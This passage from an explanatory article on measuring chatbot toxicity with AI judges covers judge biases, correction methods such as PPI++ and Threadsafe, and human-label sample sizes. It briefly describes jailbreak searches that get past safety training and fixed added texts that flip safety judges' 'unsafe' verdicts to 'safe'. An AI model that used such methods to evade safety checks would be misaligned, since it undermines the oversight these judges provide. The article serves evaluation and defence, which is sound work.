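The human labels imply a rise of about 10 points between the first turn and the eleventh, but Haiku's toxicity labels show no rise. Part of the difference comes from asking about toxicity rather than safety, since an unsafe turn need not be toxic. Even when asked about safety, though, Haiku found only half of the rise, and its labels still reversed the link between successive turns. All 14 versions of the fixed classifiers in the study also understated the rise within conversations.

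The reversal may arise because the worker and the chatbot take turns. If the worker makes a hateful remark and the chatbot politely agrees, people may call both turns unsafe while Haiku flags only the first. In the news comments, Haiku was also slightly less likely to flag a toxic reply when shown the toxic comment before it. Whatever the reason, a tester who used Haiku to check whether chatbots get worse over a long conversation could miss a large effect.

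### Are safety judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines whether judges work equally well on different chatbots and under different attacks. The researchers sent 100 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods, from plain requests to automated searches for wordings that get past a model's safety training. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Harassment and bullying was only one of the topics, so the study is mostly about dangerous help rather than abuse.

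The researchers compared these ratings with four specialized safety judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. For this they used 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful for each combination of model and attack, so that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy varied with all three things they examined:

- Model: the HarmBench classifier was right about as few as 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests, but up to 58 percent of Gemma 3 27B's. On average, replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.
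- Attack: average accuracy differed considerably between attacks, and an attack that made one model's replies hard to judge could make another's easier.
- Topic: some topics were harder than others, and the differences between individual requests were larger still.

The researchers' conclusion that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip in tests of this kind is misleading, because people rated only the replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had scored as harmful, not a random sample. Any judge that agrees with StrongREJECT on all of these replies will flag every one. If only half of them are actually harmful, its accuracy will be exactly 50 percent, however good it is on replies in general.

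Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies, 500 of them harmful, and a judge flags 450 of the harmful ones and 450 harmless ones. The judge has classified 95 percent of all the replies correctly. But if people check only the 900 flagged replies, they will find that it was right on only half of them.

The study's figures therefore describe hard cases, which one judge had already flagged. They are also little help in estimating missed harm, because nobody checked the replies that StrongREJECT passed. The researchers skipped those replies to save money, since most attacks fail and people would have spent nearly all their time reading refusals. Checking a small random sample of them would have given at least a rough estimate of the missed harm.

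The more useful result is that about four in five of the flagged replies were harmless by the human ratings. The paper reports the 1,437 harmful replies as 78 percent of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22 percent, but these percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22 percent of 6,642. The paper also states that replies became rarer with each step up the five-point scale, which would be impossible if 78 percent had scored 3 or more.

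The other judges were also poor at telling these false alarms from real harm. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one of them, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply above a harmless one 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack, where 50 percent is chance. Changing the threshold would not fix this. These results suggest that safety judges share many false alarms, so rescoring a search's results with a second judge may remove fewer false alarms than testers hope.

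### False positives gathered by repeated sampling

Many safety tests count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the replies it draws. More replies mean more chances for a false alarm, as in a search for toxic replies, so attacks that draw different numbers of replies are hard to compare. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and the chatbot never gives a harmful reply. An attack that sends each request once will appear to succeed on 0.1 percent of requests, while one that sends each request 1,000 times will appear to succeed on 63 percent.

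One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 slightly different attempts at each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack. An attack can also exploit the judge more directly by using its scores to guide the search. People's ratings of the replies did not consistently rise as these searches went on, although the researchers note that StrongREJECT had already removed most of the refusals.

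Multiplying by precision corrects too much when a request has several flagged replies. With a precision of 20 percent, a single flagged reply is probably a false alarm. But with five flagged replies whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 67 percent (1 − 0.8^5). The researchers therefore advise collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because a judge that misreads one reply to a request will often misread similar ones. A person can read the flagged replies to determine whether any are harmful.

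*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers two new test sets. The set for testing judges contains 971 replies that most of the four judges got wrong. The set for testing chatbots keeps only the 41 requests whose replies the judges assessed most accurately, which raises the judges' average accuracy from under 60 percent to 70 percent. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose requests on which the judges were accurate and then measured accuracy on the same data. The 41 requests also leave out the kinds of harm that judges handle worst, so a chatbot could do well on them and still be harmful in those areas.

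### Apologies, formatting and other matters of style

Chatbots differ in style as well as content. Some apologize constantly, and others use headings and bullet points for everything. If a judge reacts to these habits, its errors will vary from one chatbot to another.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 models from five families as judges of which of two replies was safer. The replies answered 576 prompts on toxicity, self-harm and three other subjects. In one test, the judge compared a reply with the same reply with an apology added at the start. The correct answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the apology almost every time. Most of the other judges also preferred it, though Command R preferred the original and the apology barely affected the larger Command R Plus.

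The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, where the two replies came from different chatbots and the researchers added the apology to all of one chatbot's replies. This shifted the share of comparisons that the chatbot won by at most 15 percentage points, though by more than 2 for nine of the 11 judges. Changing which reply came first shifted it by up to 29 points. A tester can cancel much of this order effect by having each pair judged in both orders, but that doesn't remove an apologetic chatbot's advantage. Longer wording had almost no effect in the realistic test.

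Judges that agreed better with people were not necessarily harder to sway. The researchers explain that if 80 percent of the safe replies in a human-labeled set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will seem to recognize safe replies. Its agreement with people will drop when it judges a chatbot that refuses without apologizing or apologizes and then complies.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had some success with a panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases. The panel was less sensitive to style than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the replies still influenced it. The researchers also suggest asking a narrower question, such as whether a reply contains violence or hate, instead of which reply is safer, but they did not test this.

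Formatting can also affect judgments, at least of general quality. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five judges chose between two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four judges preferred the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two people preferred it 57 percent of the time on average. The study did not examine whether formatting also makes a reply seem less toxic.

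Toxicity judges usually rate one reply at a time, and style can also affect these verdicts. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added short fixed texts before or after 600 otherwise unchanged replies. This barely changed the verdicts of most of the eight judges. But one addition made GPT-4o mini change 19.9 percent of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.4 percent. Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o mini hardly helped, because the model usually repeated its mistake.

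GPT-4o mini's mistakes also depended on which chatbot had written the reply. The addition reversed 39 percent of its correct verdicts on harmful replies from Vicuna 13B and 26 percent on those from Llama 2 7B, but only 8 percent on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suppose Vicuna and GPT-4 both gave harmful replies 10 percent of the time, always with this addition, and the judge made no other errors. The measured rates would be about 6 percent for Vicuna and 9 percent for GPT-4. A different addition reversed 10 to 15 percent of Llama Guard 4's verdicts for every chatbot, which would lower all the measured rates but distort a comparison much less.

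Zhou and colleagues reduced GPT-4o mini's error from 19.9 to 1.7 percent by telling it to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content. Its original instructions had already warned it about this kind of reply. But Haiku's false rise grew when Yue and Vance told it not to treat "you" as toxic. A tester who rewrites a judge's prompt to remove a bias should therefore run both versions on the same human-labeled replies from each chatbot and compare the error rates for each chatbot separately.

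## Correcting the measured rate with a small human-labeled sample

A tester can use a few hundred human-labeled replies, called a calibration sample, to correct the judge's rate for thousands more. The oldest correction method estimates the judge's error rates and uses them to estimate the true rate. Newer methods compare the judge's verdicts with human labels directly, or control which replies people label. Each method can remove the judge's bias under the right conditions, but some add so much random error that the human labels alone would give a more accurate rate.

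### Working backward from the judge's error rates

The measured rate, as shown earlier, equals the false-positive rate plus (recall − false-positive rate) × the true rate. Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides and then dividing by the term in brackets gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

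For example, if a judge with a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 4 percent flags 7.8 percent of replies, the true rate is (7.8 − 4) / (80 − 4), or 5 percent.

The highest rate that Weeks and colleagues measured on clean inputs was 21.98 percent, using a classifier that found 65.9 percent of the toxic Wikipedia comments in its test. They don't give its false-positive rate, but its precision of 95.8 percent implies a rate of about 0.3 percent if a tenth of the test comments were toxic. The corrected rate is then (21.98 − 0.3) / (65.9 − 0.3), or about 33 percent.

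The same correction gives impossible results for the chatbots retrained on clean conversations. It turns their measured rates on clean inputs, 0 percent for DD-BART and 0.04 percent for BlenderBot, into −0.46 and −0.40 percent. Software that rounds negative rates up to zero hides this problem. Chance can't explain it, because a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent would have wrongly flagged about 15 of DD-BART's 5,000 replies, and this one flagged none. Its false-positive rate must therefore be much lower on polite chatbot replies than the rate assumed for Wikipedia comments.

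The classifier's recall probably doesn't carry over either, which affects the 33 percent figure more. When used as a filter, the classifier caught about 97 percent of the toxic text in DD-BART's training data. If it recognized the chatbot's imitations of that text equally well, the true rate would be about 23 percent. Even the recall on Wikipedia comments is uncertain, because the F1 score of 83.8 percent that Weeks and colleagues also report would require a recall of about 74 percent. The correction is less reliable the more the replies used to estimate the error rates differ from the replies being corrected.

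A tester who estimates the judge's error rates from a few hundred labels also has to account for sampling error in those estimates. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both estimating the error rates and judging a limited number of replies. Its width is inversely proportional to (recall − false-positive rate), so a poor judge produces a very wide interval. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. They find that having to estimate the error rates makes the test considerably weaker.

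### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's rate on all replies and adds the average, over the calibration sample, of the human label minus the judge's verdict, counting "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0. It does not require the judge's recall or false-positive rate.

Suppose a judge flags 560 of 10,000 replies, or 5.6 percent. People label another 500 replies, drawn at random from the same test, and find 10 toxic ones, 9 of which the judge also flags. In total, the judge flags 28 of the 500. That is 18 more than people found, or 3.6 percent of the sample, so the corrected rate is 5.6 − 3.6 = 2 percent.

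Here the sample happens to match the true shares exactly. With 25 false alarms instead of 19, the judge would have flagged 34 of the 500 replies. The correction would then have been 4.8 points and the estimate 0.8 percent, even though people would still have found 10 toxic replies. Chance variation in the number of false alarms affects the estimate more than chance variation in the number of toxic replies, because false alarms are nearly twice as common.

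The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

estimate = human rate in the sample + w × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate in the sample)

A weight w of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the weight that minimizes random error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for yes-or-no labels, the best weight is the judge's precision minus the share of passed replies that are toxic, reduced slightly because the judge's overall rate is itself an estimate. In the example, 32.1 percent of flagged replies and 0.2 percent of passed ones are toxic, so the best weight is about 0.30. The weight is low because only about a third of the replies this judge flags are toxic. In the unlucky sample, the weighted estimate would be 1.6 percent instead of 0.8 percent.

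The table compares the methods by their standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The last column shows how many randomly chosen human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method, with 500 human labels | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.63 points | 500 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.05 points | about 180 |
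| Plain PPI | 0.91 points | about 240 |
| PPI++ | 0.54 points | about 680 |

With either of the two simpler corrections, the tester would have done better to ignore the judge's 10,000 verdicts and report that people found 10 toxic replies in 500. Using the judge's verdicts with PPI++ improves the estimate only as much as 180 more human labels would. Judging more replies would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error to 0.53 percentage points.

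A judge with fewer false alarms helps much more. If false alarms made up 0.4 percent of replies instead of 3.8 percent, and the judge still found nine in ten toxic replies, the standard error of PPI++ would be 0.34 points, the same as from about 1,650 human labels alone. So when toxicity is rare, testers' time is usually better spent reducing false alarms than running the judge on more replies.

Chen and colleagues prove that the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than plain PPI for any imperfect judge if the sample is large and random. They also tested the methods on real votes about which of two chatbot answers was better, using 10 percent of the votes (41 to 49) as the calibration sample. The 90 percent intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is nearly useless for a quantity between 0 and 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. But the usual formula applied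 to the calibration votes alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so these rather weak judges seem to have added no precision.

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming an unlimited number of judged replies. If the true rate is 2 percent and the judge's recall is 90 percent, the judge's false-positive rate must be below about 1.4 percent to meet their condition. None of the seven judges they tested on votes of the same kind met it, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

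### When the sample has a different share of toxic replies

Unlike PPI, the Rogan-Gladen correction still works if toxic replies are more common in the calibration sample than in the test, as long as the judge's recall and false-positive rate are the same in both. Testers often have such samples because they deliberately collect toxic replies to study the judge's mistakes.

Suppose the tester in the example uses an old sample in which half the replies are toxic. The judge flags 90 percent of the toxic replies and 3.9 percent of the harmless ones. That is 46.9 percent of the sample, 3.1 points less than people flagged. Plain PPI adds these 3.1 points to the 5.6 percent measured in the test and gets 8.7 percent, more than four times the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 2 percent.

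However, it is a strong assumption that the judge's error rates are the same on the labeled sample as on the test. A sample collected for its toxic replies may contain mostly crude abuse, which is easy to detect, and its harmless replies may be unusually borderline. A random sample from the test avoids both problems, and PPI++ is the better method when such a sample is available.

### Choosing which replies people label

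People who label a random sample of 500 replies spend most of their time reading obviously harmless ones. Design-based sampling lets the tester select some replies more often than others, as long as every reply has a known chance of selection. Each labeled reply is then weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a reply with a 1-in-40 chance counts as 40 replies.

In the example, the tester could have people label 250 of the 560 flagged replies and 250 of the 9,440 passed ones, chosen at random within each group. Each labeled reply stands for 2.24 replies in the flagged group and about 38 in the passed group. If people find 80 toxic replies in the flagged sample and one in the passed sample, the estimated total is 80 × 2.24 + 38, or about 217 toxic replies, a rate of 2.2 percent. The standard error is 0.33 points, about half what it would be if the 500 replies were drawn at random from all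 10,000.

The judge's mistakes cannot bias this estimate, because the weights depend only on how the tester drew the sample. A useless judge would only waste human labels on the wrong replies. But the estimate can be biased if some replies have no chance of selection, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where people rated only replies that a judge had flagged.

An unbiased estimate can still be misleading in a single sample. Only about 20 of the 9,440 passed replies are toxic, so about 59 percent of samples of 250 would contain none of them. The tester would then typically report 1.8 percent and calculate a standard interval as if the judge had missed no toxic replies. Using the judge's scores instead of its yes-or-no verdicts can help, because the tester can then sample more of the passed replies that came close to the threshold.

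### Threadsafe

In the news comments studied by Yue and Vance, the Rogan-Gladen correction more than doubled the false trend in Claude Haiku's labels, and adding validation labels doesn't solve this problem. Yue and Vance simulated the correction with 2,000 human labels for 471 combinations of labeler, dataset and pattern, such as the trend over reply depth. In 89 percent of these combinations, the corrected 95 percent interval contained the value from human labels less than 90 percent of the time, and in the median combination it practically never did. Calibration, which uses a human-labeled sample to convert the judge's scores into probabilities, failed in a similar way. Its intervals contained the right value in 21 percent of simulations with 250 labels and only 5 percent with 8,000, because more labels narrowed the interval around a wrong value.

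Their own method, Threadsafe, combines design-based sampling with predictions from the judge:

1. The judge and several cheap classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a pilot sample, which uses a tenth of the labeling budget.
3. A statistical model learns to predict the human label from the scores and the comment's position in the discussion.
4. People label four more batches. A comment's chance of selection increases with its influence on the result and with the model's uncertainty about its label. The model learns from each batch before the next draw.
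5. The final estimate adds up the model's predictions for all comments and corrects them with the human labels, each weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection.

For a plain toxicity rate, every comment has the same influence, so selection depends only on how uncertain the model is about each comment. Before any adjustments, a comment with a predicted 50 percent chance of being toxic is about five times as likely to be selected as one with a 1 percent chance. Threadsafe also draws at least a tenth of each batch uniformly at random, in case the model is confidently wrong about some kinds of comment.

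Yue and Vance tested the method on datasets in which people had already labeled every comment, so they knew the right answer. They ran 500 simulated audits for each method, labeling budget, and judge-dataset pair. The table gives the coverage, the share of audits in which the 95 percent interval contained the right answer, with the lowest result for any pair in brackets. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) here uses the same kind of prediction model as Threadsafe but has people label comments drawn uniformly at random. The last column gives the typical width of Threadsafe's intervals divided by the typical width of the other method's, for 1,000 to 8,000 labels.

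| Method | Coverage, 250 labels | Coverage, 1,000 to 8,000 labels | Relative width of Threadsafe's intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% (92%) | 94.9% (92%) | – |
| DSL | 93.1% (79%) | 94.4% (87%) | 0.75 |
| PPI++ | 89.1% (55%) | 93.8% (68%) | 0.63 |
| Human labels alone, drawn uniformly | 90.3% (59%) | 94.2% (80%) | 0.51 |

Threadsafe had both the most reliable and the narrowest intervals. Its intervals were 0.75 times as wide as DSL's, and since width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, DSL would need nearly 80 percent more labels to match it. Threadsafe's coverage also never fell below 91 percent across five artificial judges designed to mislead it, while that of PPI++ fell as low as 80 percent. One of these judges gave correct scores near the top of each discussion and reversed scores further down.

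These results mostly concern trends, and the advantage is probably smaller for a plain toxicity rate. PPI++ failed worst when estimating trends over discussion size, which depend heavily on a few comments in small discussions that a uniform sample rarely includes. A plain rate counts every reply equally. Threadsafe's intervals for the overall share of toxic comments were also reliable, containing the true value 95 percent of the time.

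Even an efficient method needs many labels to detect a small effect. For the trend over reply depth, Threadsafe's margin of error was 1.34 points per level with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels were typically enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93 points per level, but 8,000 were too few to distinguish the human labels' fall of 0.12 from no trend.

### What to report

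Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a corrected rate with an interval that reflects both samples, instead of the judge's raw rate. Readers also need the raw rate and the counts behind the judge's recall and false-positive rate, since a recall of 90 percent is imprecise if it comes from 9 of 10 toxic replies. The rate from human labels alone is worth adding because it requires no extra labeling and helps readers see whether the judge improved the estimate.

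Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, advise researchers to register their choice of model and prompt in advance and to report every combination they try. They had 18 language models label data for 37 tasks from published social-science studies, then used those labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. With a few models and some rewordings of the prompt, they could produce a statistically significant effect for 94 percent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. A developer who tried several judges and reported only the one that made a new filter look best could also mislead readers, even unintentionally.

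They also found that 100 human labels often led to fewer false findings than 100,000 model labels. When there was no real effect, researchers using only 100 human labels would have reported one about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent for those who mixed human and model labels without correction. Corrections such as DSL brought false findings down to the expected level, but the share of real effects that the analysis missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. A corrected comparison of chatbot toxicity may therefore fail to detect a real improvement, so a developer should not take "no significant difference" as proof that two chatbots are equally toxic.

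### Sharing one sample between chatbots

Estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every chatbot avoids the expense of labeling a separate sample for each, but it can lead to wrong comparisons between chatbots. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges graded answers to exam questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the difference between the recall and false-positive rate of one judge, Mistral Large, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In one biology comparison, a Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence.

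Fiedler recommends calculating recall minus the false-positive rate for each model, and sharing a sample only if the difference between models is small relative to its uncertainty. This check is too weak for rare toxicity. In the earlier example, two chatbots have the same true rate of 2 percent, and the judge's recall is 90 percent for both, but its false-positive rate is 1 percent for the first and 4 percent for the second. Fiedler's measure is 0.89 for the first and 0.86 for the second, which seems close enough to suggest they can share a sample. But correcting the second chatbot's rate with the first one's error rates gives 5.3 percent instead of the true 2 percent. Comparing the false-positive rates directly is safer.

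That comparison also requires a fair number of labels. If the false-positive rates are 1 percent for one chatbot and 4 percent for the other, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points with 100 harmless replies from each, so a tester could easily miss the gap. With 500 from each, the standard error is about 1 point.

### A procedure for the calibration sample

A tester can combine these results into the following procedure:

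1. Fix the definition of toxicity and the judge's model version, prompt and threshold before drawing the sample. Use other labeled replies to develop the prompt, because a judge will look better on the replies that the tester used to improve it.
2. Run the judge on every reply in the test.
3. Divide the replies into the groups that the study will compare, such as chatbots, topics, or early and late turns.
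4. Within each group, draw replies at random, taking a larger share of the flagged and borderline ones. Give every reply some chance of selection, and record that chance.
5. Have people label the replies using the study's definition, with the same context for each reply and without seeing the judge's verdict. Keep the number of raters per reply fixed, because one rater's opinion and a majority vote measure different things. In Yue and Vance's simulations, using one rater per comment made the intervals 1.53 times as wide as using the full set of existing ratings, while a majority of three made them 1.16 times as wide.
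6. Estimate the rate in each group with weights based on the recorded chances. If the sample is uniform, use PPI++ instead.
7. Store the replies, the individual human labels and the chances of selection, so that others can repeat the calculation or test another judge.

Whether the tester can reuse the sample later depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the tester should do |
|---|---|
| More replies from the same pipeline and the same kind of test | Keep the sample and its labels |
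| New judge, prompt or threshold | Run the new judge on all the replies and keep the human labels |
| New definition of toxicity | Have people relabel the same replies |
| Retrained chatbot, or new instructions or filters | Draw and label a new sample |
| New test messages, simulated user or language | Draw and label a new sample |

When only the judge changes, the recorded chances of selection remain valid, even if they depended on the old judge's verdicts, because they describe how the tester drew the sample. When the chatbot or the test changes, the old sample no longer represents the replies the tester wants to measure. A company that retrains its chatbot every week may not be able to afford to label a full sample each time. It could label a small random sample from each version and pool the labels to estimate the average rate over several weeks, but it would need a full sample to tell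 whether a particular update made the chatbot more toxic.

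## How many conversations and human labels are enough

A language model can judge 100,000 replies for about $100, but testing more replies only reduces the random error from having a limited sample. It doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, and it helps less if many replies come from the same conversations. In many tests, the number of human labels limits how accurately the toxicity rate can be estimated.

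### When a test finds nothing

If a chatbot gives n independent replies and none is toxic, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its rate of toxic replies is below about 3/n. A chatbot with a true rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of giving n clean replies, and that chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A thousand clean replies therefore show only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a chatbot writing a million replies a day would give 3,000 toxic ones. It takes about 30,000 clean replies to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

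When two models both show no failures in testing, the results also don't show which model is better. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a model to avoid a security flaw in code. Typically, neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one made the mistake in 2,000 tries. It took a few hundred thousand tries to show that fine-tuning had made the mistake rarer. OpenAI similarly warns about the alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

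A large test also needs a judge with very few false alarms. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is toxic, and the judge catches every toxic reply but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million replies, it flags 100 toxic ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags are correct. Testing ten million replies would produce ten times as many of both kinds of flag. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. To show that the rate is below that, people would have to label 30,000 harmless replies and find that the judge had flagged none of them.

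People could instead read just the 5,100 flagged replies and find the 100 toxic ones. This would show that at least about 1 in 10,000 replies is toxic, but not how many more are, because a real judge also misses some. If people read another 3,000 replies that the judge passed and found nothing toxic, up to 0.1 percent of the passed replies could still be toxic, ten times the rate they had found. A large judged test is therefore good for finding rare toxic replies but poor for showing that there are none.

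### Telling near-perfect scores apart

Developers' published safety scores are often close to perfect. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84 percent of requests that broke the rules, about 1.4 percentage points less than Claude Opus 4.6. That small difference means Mythos Preview gave almost three times as many harmful replies. These figures cover many kinds of harm, not just abuse.

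With perfect grading, about 1,150 prompts per model would give a tester an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size. The number of prompts needed grows quickly as scores approach 100 percent. The table shows how many independent replies a tester needs from each of two chatbots for an 80 percent chance of detecting that one is twice as toxic as the other, at the usual 5 percent significance level. For both chatbots, the imperfect judge catches 90 percent of toxic replies and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of non-toxic ones.

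| True toxicity rates | Replies per chatbot, perfect judge | Replies per chatbot, imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 123,000 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 | 10 million |

In the last row, the imperfect judge's measured rates differ by 0.009 percentage points. If its false-positive rate were 0.50 percent for one chatbot and 0.51 percent for the other, that alone would produce a difference of about this size. No affordable human-labeled sample could rule out such a small gap in false-positive rates.

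Harder prompts make models easier to tell apart. OpenAI tests for disallowed content with a standard set and a harder "challenge" set meant to measure further progress, and an automatic grader checks whether the replies are unsafe. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and human red-teaming. GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe replies to 1.8 percent of the hard prompts for hate and harassment. About 2,600 such prompts would distinguish it from a model with half that rate. In ordinary use, where its forecast harassment rate is 8.6 per 100,000 replies, the same comparison would take about 550,000 replies.

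Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5's overall performance on its safeguards tests as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A result like this can mean that two models are equally safe or that the test was too small to show a difference. Readers need the number of prompts and a confidence interval to tell which.

### Replies from the same conversation

The calculations so far assume that replies are independent, but replies from one conversation usually resemble each other. A chatbot that has just insulted a user is more likely to do it again, as Perez and colleagues found. Ten replies from one conversation therefore provide less information than ten replies from separate conversations. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, for which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work by Kish from 1965:

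design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here, m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between replies from the same conversation. Dividing the total number of replies by the design effect gives the number of independent replies that would be equally informative. Kohli's formula for the effective number of judges on a panel works the same way.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 conversations with ten replies each, and the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 10,000 replies carry about as much information as 3,600 independent ones. If 2 percent of the replies are toxic, the 95 percent interval is about 1.5 to 2.5 percent, whereas treating them as independent would give 1.7 to 2.3 percent.

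Running more conversations helps much more than making each one longer. Doubling the length to 20 replies raises the effective number only to about 4,200, while doubling the number of conversations raises it to about 7,100. With a correlation of 0.2, a conversation of any length counts as no more than five independent replies. Long conversations are still needed to find out whether a chatbot gets worse as a conversation goes on.

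The tester can avoid guessing the correlation by calculating each conversation's toxicity rate separately and basing the standard error on how much these rates vary. The same problem arises when a tester draws several replies to one message or reuses a scenario, as Liao and colleagues did in *CompanionSafe*.

### Testing whether a chatbot is below a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the toxicity rate is below a limit. The test by Feng and colleagues is designed so that a chatbot exactly at the limit has only about a 5 percent chance of passing. It first calculates F, the share of replies that the judge would flag if the chatbot's true rate were equal to the limit L:

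F = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × L

The chatbot passes if the judge flags less than F minus a safety margin:

threshold = F − 1.645 × √(A + B + C)

- A = F × (1 − F) / number of judged replies
- B = L² × recall × (1 − recall) / number of toxic replies with human labels
- C = (1 − L)² × false-positive rate × (1 − false-positive rate) / number of harmless replies with human labels

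A is the chance variation in the judged replies. B and C reflect uncertainty about the judge's recall and false-positive rate, which the tester has to estimate from human labels. With the factor of 1.645, a chatbot at the limit has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing.

Suppose the limit is 5 percent and people have labeled 50 toxic and 450 harmless replies. The judge has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent on these replies, so F is 9.25 percent. With 10,000 judged replies, the margin is 1.71 percentage points, and the chatbot passes if the judge flags less than 7.54 percent of its replies. After correction for the judge's errors, that threshold corresponds to a toxicity rate of about 3.0 percent. The table shows how this toxicity rate changes with the size of the test.

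| Judged replies | Human labels | Chatbot passes if its estimated rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 3.0% |
| Unlimited | 500 | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.2% |
| None | 500, drawn at random from the test | 3.4% |

Increasing the number of judged replies from 10,000 to an unlimited number hardly reduces the uncertainty, while collecting ten times as many human labels reduces it a lot. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate (88 percent of A + B + C in the second row), so the tester should mainly label more harmless replies.

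The tester would do better without this judge. A chatbot with a true rate of 2 percent would pass about 79 percent of the time with 10,000 judged replies, but about 97 percent of the time if people labeled 500 random replies instead. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would be worth using, since the chatbot would then pass with an estimated rate of up to 4.0 percent. Feng and colleagues find that the judge has to be better when the chatbot's true rate is lower.

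The researchers tried the test on three datasets, 1,000 times in each setting. In two of these, Jigsaw's toxic comments and a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, a "failure" meant that a small language model had misclassified a comment, not that a chatbot had been toxic. The third, SafeRLHF, contains replies from Alpaca 7B, an early chatbot, with human safety labels. On all three, the test kept wrongful passes to about 5 percent. With a reliable judge, it passed more of the models that should have passed than a test using human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still, especially with poor judges, but both methods fell well short of an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates.

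Part of this gap comes from small calibration samples. In four examples, Feng and colleagues estimated the error rates of one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, from 25 tweets. The estimated false-positive rates were 0, 8, 16 and 53 percent. With the 53 percent estimate, the test wrongly passed a classifier with a 41 percent error rate, above the limit of 30 percent. They chose these examples to show how the methods can disagree, so typical samples may vary less.

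A tester who already knows roughly how good the judge is can rule out such extreme estimates, for instance by assuming a recall of at least 80 percent. Such assumptions helped most with fewer than 50 labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and lets them differ between parts of a test. But if the assumed range is wrong, the test may pass too many unsafe chatbots, and the right range may differ from one chatbot to the next.

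### When a judge saves at most half the human labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a more general limit on what a judge can save. They consider a tester who has a random sample of human labels and any number of yes-or-no verdicts from a judge, and who wants an unbiased estimate of a model's score. Whatever method the tester uses, the judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

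1 / (1 − r²)

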